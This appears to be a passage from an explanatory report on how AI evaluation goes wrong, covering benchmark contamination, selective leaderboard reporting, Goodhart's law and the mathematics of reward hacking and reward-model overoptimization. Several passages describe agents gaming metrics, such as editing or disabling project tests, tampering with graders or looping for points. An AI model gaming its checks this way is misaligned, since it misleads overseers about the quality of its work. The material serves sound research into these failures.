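A test set can also leak into the model's training data, which developers call contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, even if its developers never looked at a test score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and the faulty tests described earlier. The benchmark's tasks come from public code that many companies use for training.

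OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, involving the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, which evidently came from the software's later history.

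OpenAI ran the probe of three models mentioned earlier to see how widespread the problem was. It had GPT-5 question them about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the solutions and change its approach between turns. A separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from one fix word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem and its solution, including line numbers.

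Faulty tests make contamination worse. If a test rejects correct solutions that lack an unstated detail, a model that has memorized the detail gains an advantage unrelated to programming skill. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, and the leading score had risen only 6 points in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that memorization explains all 31, or how many points contamination adds overall. But differences of a few points between leading models could reflect how much of the benchmark was in each model's training data.

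OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. As described earlier, OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because some tasks were broken, so a benchmark relatively free of contamination can still be a poor test.

Developers can password-protect benchmarks or add canary strings, unique pieces of text that let them find the files in training data and remove them. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges this takes a lot of resources.

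### Publishing only the best score

Selective reporting can inflate published results even when the test is new and uncontaminated. The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into scores, scaled so that a model scoring 100 points above another would win about 64% of the votes between them.

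Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. The team collected random comparisons from the site and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The companies did not have to publish every result, so they could release the version with the highest score.

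To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points for 10.

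LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of votes from 50% to less than 52%, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for.

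The overlapping intervals support Singh and colleagues' main point. The copies were equally good, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained from luck alone. The copies' intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high. LMArena is right that new votes reduce the error. If the winner then doubled its votes, its score would be only about 11 points too high on average. But a model often gets the most attention in its first days on a leaderboard, when the error is largest.

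Some of the gain may also be real, since companies usually test versions that differ. LMArena says that helping them find the best one is a good thing. Its first reply stressed that it publishes only the released model's score, but the programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the point. If the other scores stay secret, readers can't tell how many versions a company tried, and companies have an incentive to keep trying more.

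The two sides also disagree about data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than 30%. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Still, the experiment shows that training on one kind of prompt can raise a score without much general improvement.

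LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would make every score public and bar providers from withdrawing any.

### Tests unlike real work

A fresh, uncontaminated and fully reported test can still mislead if its tasks differ from the agent's eventual work. Suppose an agent completes 80% of bug fixes but only 40% of requests for new features. It will score 76% on a test with nine bug fixes for every new feature, but succeed only 60% of the time if users ask for equal numbers of both. The test's confidence interval doesn't account for this difference, because it covers only the error from sampling tasks like those in the test.

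The ImageNet replication found an 11-point drop even though the researchers tried to copy the original test. Software projects differ from one another far more than those two sets of photographs did, and all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term external validity for whether a result carries over to other settings, and notes that agents can also undermine it by looking up answers or tampering with graders.

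### Metrics fixed in advance by law

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to decide how they will judge a system before they test it. High-risk systems would normally include an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that fixes software bugs. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 8, developers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" before the systems go on the market or into service.

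The requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the law, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Developers who follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

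Article 9 doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". One reasonable reading is a minimum success rate with a required level of confidence. For example, a developer might have to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time. The agent would then need to solve at least 462 tasks on a 500-task test (92.4%), or 96 on a 100-task test. Because the required score is higher on a smaller test, developers would have a reason to use a larger one.

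Fixing the metric in advance prevents developers from choosing one after they see the results. If a system has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. A developer who could pick the metric afterwards could report that pass and omit the failures. Committing to one metric keeps the chance of a lucky pass at 5%, and committing to a threshold prevents anyone from lowering it after a disappointing score.

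However, paragraph 8 doesn't limit how often developers may repeat a test, or forbid them to tune the system against the same metric first. It requires the metric to suit the system's purpose, but someone still has to judge whether it does, and choosing a poor metric early doesn't improve it. CoastRunners already had its scoring rules when OpenAI trained an agent on it, and the agent still drove in circles.

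## Why a rising metric can stop serving the goal

Developers usually adopt a metric because it tracks the goal in the attempts they have seen. For instance, patches that pass a project's tests are generally better than patches that fail them. But tuning searches for attempts that score higher than the ones developers have seen, and the metric may not track the goal in these new attempts.

### Four mechanisms

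*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. They have different causes but often occur together.

The regressional mechanism affects every imprecise metric. If a score equals the goal plus random noise, the highest scores tend to reflect both good work and good luck, which is the selection bias described earlier. This does little harm by itself, because the top scorer's expected performance on the goal is still at least as high as any other's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this mechanism is the easiest to counter, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score.

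The extremal mechanism appears when tuning pushes the metric beyond the range in which developers observed it. They may have had too simple a picture of how the metric relates to the goal. Suppose that among human patches of 10 to 200 lines, the shorter ones contain fewer bugs. An agent tuned to write short patches might delete the whole feature that contains the bug. The relationship can also change at some point. A faster software library usually contains better code, but beyond a certain speed the only way to go faster is to skip the work, as the BoringSSL code did when it reused stored outputs. *Embedded Agency* compares this mechanism to extrapolating from data rather than interpolating, and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional mechanism because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

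The causal mechanism arises when developers act on something that accompanied success without causing it. Suppose a coding agent's successful attempts usually include a new test, because the agent writes one only when it has understood the bug. If developers change the prompt to require a new test, every attempt will include one, but the agent will understand no more bugs than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

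In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different goals responds to the metric. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In such cases, people respond to the designers' incentive by changing something the designers had assumed would stay fixed, which raises the metric. For example, the designers of a coding metric might assume that the test files stay as they are, while the agent learns to edit them.

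With agents, the causal and adversarial mechanisms are hard to distinguish, because training can reinforce edits to the tests whether or not the agent has goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied models too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and warns that its findings may not extend to models that can.

### Why the largest errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens to the goal as selection gets stricter. In their model,

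*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the metric, *G* the goal and *ξ* the error. They assume at first that the error is independent of the goal. Optimisation keeps only the top fraction *α* of candidates as ranked by *M*, so a smaller *α* means stricter selection.

In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between metric and goal within that top fraction falls to about zero, so selecting more strictly doesn't help. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting more strictly does harm.

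Which form applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a sound repair has a true value of 1 and a useless edit has a true value of 0. To score above a threshold *m*, the repair needs an error above *m* − 1, while the useless edit needs an error above *m*. The table shows how many times as likely the sound repair is to get through:

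| Threshold *m* | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 1. The power-law errors are always at least 1, and the chance that one exceeds *x* is *x*<sup>−2.5</sup>.

With normal errors, raising the threshold makes it increasingly likely that a passing attempt is a sound repair. Raising it doesn't change that likelihood if the errors are exponential, which is the weak form. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, so very large ones are uncommon but not negligible. When an attempt scores above 10, nearly all of its score comes from error, and a useless edit is almost as likely as a sound repair to receive an error that large.

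With the power-law errors in the table, raising the threshold first increases the average true value of the selected attempts, then decreases it. If the true values of all attempts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 before any selection. The average among selected attempts climbs to about 0.64 at a threshold near 2, then drops to 0.55 at a threshold of 5 and 0.52 at 10. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches 0.5, the same as picking at random.

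### How strict is too strict

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb. Selecting a smaller fraction than

*α* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1)

can be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation between metric and goal before selection. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.484, which they round up to 49%, so keeping fewer than about half of the candidates can already backfire. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-64 sampling, which keeps the top 1.6%, is nearly as strict.

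With normal errors the same correlations are much less worrying. The following figures are for a correlation of 0.9, with the goal measured in standard deviations above its average:

| Fraction selected | Average goal | Correlation within the selected group |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.56 | 0.43 |

As selection becomes stricter, the metric ranks the finalists less accurately, but the finalists keep getting better. The correlation between the metric and the goal among the finalists eventually approaches zero, but so slowly that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak version of Goodhart's law.

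The rule of thumb is also rough for heavy-tailed errors. It comes from calculations that assume the goal has an upper limit and the errors are small, but a correlation of 0.9 implies fairly large errors. If the goal has a heavy tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, a very high score probably reflects very good work, and the correlation within the top fraction approaches 1. When the error's tail is heavier, the strong form applies, but it may set in late. In one example, the rule of thumb would put the limit at about one candidate in 256, but the harm begins only at about one in 4 million.

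For coding agents, the risk depends largely on whether the metric has an upper limit. A pass-or-fail score can be wrong by at most 1, and once developers keep only passing attempts, they can't use the score to select more strictly. The risk then depends on how many of those attempts are exploits. A speed-up or a reward model's score has no upper limit, so one large error can outrank every legitimate attempt. The model of selection also assumes a fixed pool of candidates, but reinforcement learning changes the pool and can make a rare error common.

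### When the error depends on the goal

When an agent can game a metric, it is a poor assumption that the metric's errors are independent of the quality of the work. An agent that disables a project's tests inflates its score while damaging the project, so some of the worst attempts have the largest errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm in such cases can be unlimited. In their example, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. Stricter selection then favours the outcomes with the heaviest tails, and the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

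El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what a user wants. The metric underestimated this effect, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across different versions of the system. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions, the best one scored 56,539 on the goal. The version with the highest metric scored 61,099 on the metric but only 986 on the goal. The two versions differed only in the number that controls how far the recommendations move after each response from the user (0.31 in the best version and 0.19 in the other). They don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a metric can correlate well with the goal overall even when the version that scores highest on the metric does very badly on the goal.

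Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and redefine the forms of the law by what happens to the goal. The law is benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though the correlation vanishes, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, the example with normal errors is benign, and the power-law example, in which the goal returned to its starting average, changes from strong to weak.

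They first consider a goal and an error that are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them. At a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If the goal varies more than the error does (*a* > *b*), this fraction is positive for every possible covariance, so the goal keeps rising with the metric and the law stays benign. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and no covariance, each extra point on the metric comes with a gain of 0.8 points in the goal. A covariance of 0.3 lowers that gain to 0.70, because error makes up more of each high score.

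Without the condition on the variances, the goal can fall as the metric rises even when neither distribution has a heavy tail. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. These values describe a very noisy metric that tends to overrate bad work and underrate good work.

The other case combines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. Here the law is strong, and the expected goal falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−2.5</sup>, doubling a high threshold divides the expected goal by about 5.7. With a lighter tail, where the chance is proportional to *x*<sup>−4</sup>, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 16. This is one constructed example, and other kinds of dependence could behave differently,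 but it shows that developers judging a metric need to consider which attempts receive the errors as well as how large the errors are.

### When a better score can mean a worse policy

Tail results concern averages over many candidates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, instead ask whether it is even possible for a policy to improve on the proxy while getting worse on the true reward. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the average total reward that a policy *π* earns under one reward function, and *J*₂(*π*) the average under another. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

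*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the value under one function while lowering it under the other. A reward function is trivial on the set if it gives every policy there the same value, and two functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically.

The main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many situations and actions. It concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning that around some policy, the set includes every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they are equivalent on it. Any proxy that ranks some policies above others, but doesn't rank them all exactly as the true reward does, is therefore hackable.

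Suppose a coding agent fixes the reported bug in a fraction *x* of its attempts and updates the documentation in a fraction *y*. Developers value both equally, so the true reward is *x* + *y*, but the tests measure only *x*. If the agent moves from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.2), its test score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the true reward falls from 1.1 to 0.9.

Those two points are only examples. From any policy the agent can adjust freely, it can raise *x* slightly and lower *y* by twice as much. A step that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward exists whenever their directions of steepest increase differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this idea to prove the theorem again, within a wider theory that also covers agents planning with inaccurate models of their environment.

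Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when developers consider only policies that already score well, because the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best score also contains an open set. So does the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

### Choosing from a finite list

The result is different when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those are worth more together. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

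But the proxy that counts two rooms is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also clean the attic 10% of the time, a robot that does only that scores 0.1 on the proxy, and its true value is also 0.1. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, though its true value is 1.

Under Skalse and colleagues' original theorem for finite lists of policies, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. The comparison between policies depends on these counts, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less.

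A set of two different policies shows why the correction is necessary, since two points always lie on a line. Suppose the true reward ranks A above B. A non-trivial proxy must either rank A higher, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or rank B higher, which makes the two rewards a hackable pair. With three policies that don't lie on a line, a proxy can also lose a distinction without reversing any ranking. In the coding example, let A be (0.9, 0.8), B (0.6, 0.5) and C (0.6, 0.2). The true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy *x* also puts A first but gives B and C the same score.

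When developers choose among twenty finished prompts or checkpoints, the list is finite, so the corrected theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that their metric is one. Adding the policy (0.7, 0.2) to the list would make *x* hackable, because *x* would rank that policy above B.

### Does this make gaming inevitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes reward hacking as inevitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. "Hacking" here means only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Training won't necessarily move an agent from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

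In the coding example, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to increase *x* and leave *y* alone, which also raises the true reward. Harm comes only if fixing more bugs takes effort away from documentation. Suppose limited time restricts the agent to policies with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1. Starting from (0.6, 0.5), training can raise *x* to about 0.87 without changing *y*, which raises the true reward from 1.1 to 1.37. After that, *x* can grow only if *y* shrinks. If training continues to (1, 0), the true reward falls to 1, lower than where it started. The reward functions stay the same throughout, so whether tuning helps or harms depends on the trade-offs the agent faces and on when training stops.

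The definition of hackability is also very strict, counting a disagreement even if the difference is one part in a million. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* accepts that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The definition also counts policies that the proxy underrates, such as excellent but complicated behaviour that training is unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which won't solve climate change by chance.

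The theorem doesn't strictly cover the agents that developers tune today. An open set of policies requires being able to adjust the action probabilities separately in every situation. A language model can encounter far more possible texts than it has weights, so changing its behaviour in one situation also changes it in others. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets of policies without an open set and fails for others. Even so, when a model has many adjustable weights, some small change to them will usually help the proxy and hurt the goal.

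In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly that some gap between what developers intend and how a model behaves is inevitable. They reason that the objective never captures exactly what developers want, and that a trained model never satisfies its objective exactly because its capacity, its data and the optimisation process are all limited. Nobody has described this gap mathematically, so nobody can tell whether it is the kind that produces the strong form of Goodhart's law. Maier et al. consider the strong form plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how far developers optimise it.

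It is hard to dispute that a gap exists, but that doesn't establish that the strong form is the default. The same mathematics gives a benign result for normally distributed errors under fairly mild conditions, and not knowing the shape of an error's tail isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. Their claim that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance is more persuasive, because the calculations above require knowing the error's distribution, and developers rarely do. However, developers may be able to notice the breaking point when they reach it if they have a separate, reliable measure of the goal, as Deng, Huang and colleagues did in their mathematics experiment.

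### Goldilocks' law

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves two results about agents rewarded only for outcomes, one for highly capable agents and the other for limited ones.

For a highly capable agent, a safe proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward. "Safe" means that the agent's average true reward stays above a chosen threshold *V*. The minimum is

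(1/*p*) × KL(*V* ‖ *v*).

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and *v* reflects how well things turn out when an agent optimises an arbitrary reward. The KL divergence compares two yes-or-no events with probabilities *V* and *v*. If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

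For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, though such estimates are very sensitive to the inputs. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to let groups of similar outcomes share the same reward, and they argue that the requirement would remain enormous. But this version still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another, whereas developers use reward models because they expect human judgements to generalise.

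The result for limited agents is called Goldilocks' law. It assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. This gives a starting distribution *P*₀. The agent then picks the distribution *P* that maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀),

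where *λ* is the optimisation pressure. This is the same kind of objective as the KL-penalised training described earlier, with *λ* equal to 1/*β*. The theorem also requires some chance that the starting policies differ in their true value, because otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

Under these conditions, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still make the agent do better than it did at the start, at some positive pressure. A poor proxy can thus be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard.

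The proof builds such a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number *η* and adding independent, normally distributed noise. As the pressure rises from zero, the average true reward at first grows at a rate of *η* times the expected variance in true value among the starting policies. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0 and 1, and *η* is 0.1. The variance is 0.25, so the rate is 0.025, and a pressure of 0.1 raises the average true reward from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

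The theorem guarantees only that some proxy helps. A particular developer's proxy may not, and the gain may be tiny, as the example shows. The theorem also doesn't establish that more pressure eventually does harm. More pressure never does harm in the two-policy example, because an agent that always picks the policy with the higher proxy score still gets the better one about 53% of the time. The harmful side of Goldilocks' law comes from the theorem about highly capable agents, so it depends on that theorem's stronger assumptions.

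## How far a proxy can be optimised before the goal suffers

To find the point at which a rising proxy score stops helping the goal, researchers need many judgements of how well the goal is being met. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of human judgements by using a large reward model instead. Several later studies use the same design.

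### The gold-model experiment

The researchers treated the scores of the large "gold" model, which had 6 billion weights, as the truth. They used its comparisons between pairs of answers to written instructions to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

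Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score under best-of-n followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*),

and under reinforcement learning it followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

The constants *a* and *b* differ between methods and proxies. A larger *a* means a faster initial rise, and a larger *b* means an earlier decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then checked it with up to 60,000.

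Best-of-n has a KL divergence that anyone can calculate. Rank all possible outputs from worst (0) to best (1) by proxy score, and assume no ties. Sampling once makes every rank *u* equally likely, while keeping the best of *n* multiplies the likelihood of rank *u* by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, over the outputs that best-of-n selects. Since log *u* averages −1/*n* for those outputs,

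KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25. The slope of the curve, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero at *d* = 2, where the true gain peaks. The gain then falls back to zero at *d* = 4.

| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

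With these invented coefficients, a developer who stops anywhere near the peak loses little of the best possible gain. Ten samples achieve 83% of that gain, and overshooting the peak sevenfold reduces it by only 5%.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also declined more slowly. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

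Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, *a* stayed nearly constant as proxy size increased, while *b* shrank smoothly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but training on the same data four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

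Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, for the reasons given in the previous section. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, since optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

The main limitation is that the gold standard is itself a model. The experiment measures how a small model departs from a large one, and misses any gap between the large model and what people want. A gold model trained on those judges' choices would have rewarded the robot claw that only appeared to grasp an object. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also used a large reward model as the truth in one experiment, and found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. The gold score may therefore keep rising after real quality has started to fall.

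### Training without a reward model

Some methods train a policy directly on people's choices, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. That formula gives the policy for a known reward, so it also gives the reward for which a known policy would be optimal:

*r*(*y*) = *β* log( *π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*) ) + a constant.

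The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven values of *β* and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a weak limit on that movement, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. IPO and larger models were less prone to the decline.

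The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n curve. Developers would have trouble finding the peak from the usual training statistics, because neither the training loss nor the accuracy at predicting choices tracked summary quality among models of the same size.

### Collecting new feedback as the policy changes

A proxy becomes less reliable as the policy starts producing unfamiliar outputs, so developers can collect judgements of those outputs and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their curve. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by

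*b d* log *k*.

Going from one round to two would add 0.69*bd*, and going from three to four would add 0.29*bd*.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even far from the starting policy, though some over-optimisation remained. The gains shrank with each round, as the formula suggests, and had largely faded after three rounds for most methods.

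Training each new proxy on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was also much safer than continuing from the latest one, because a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover even with a better proxy. But restarting discards what the policy had learned, and every round requires fresh judgements of the goal.

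### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report newer measurements at a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the KL divergence that developers allow should depend on the amount of data.

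Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *m* such draws is on average at most *σ*√(2 log *m*) above the mean. Since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about any others, they limit how good an answer anyone can pick. A separate argument limits the gain at a KL divergence of *K* to *σ*√(2*K*). Together these give

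gain ≤ *σ* √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ),

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, rising by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in comparisons. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8*σ* to 5.2*σ*, so 500 times the data allows at most 37% more improvement.

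In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preference labels. However, a curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, and only the larger proxies gave statistically significant evidence against it. The experiments show strongly diminishing returns more clearly than the exact law. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy's weights.

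### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

All these results suggest limiting how far optimisation goes. Developers usually do this with a KL penalty, which they can apply without measuring the goal. But they need some measure of the goal to choose the penalty's strength, since a penalty that is too weak lets the policy continue past the point where goal performance peaks, and one that is too strong prevents useful learning.

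In the gold-model experiment, the penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the policy's movement sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on a proxy and training on the true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens or the proxy's errors increase. For example, if the proxy overrates an output by 0.3, that error multiplies the output's odds by 2.7 when the penalty coefficient is 0.3, and by 20 when it is 0.1.

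*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of a proxy score above *x* is *x*<sup>−2.5</sup>. A new policy behaves as before in 99% of attempts and produces an output that scores above 1,000 in the other 1%. The average proxy reward rises by at least 10, for a KL divergence of only 0.12. If the new policy instead produces an output that scores above 1 million in one attempt in 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.0002.

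Such a policy almost always acts like the original, so its true performance hardly improves and the penalty for the change is very small. With exponential errors, the 1% version would require a divergence of about 10.

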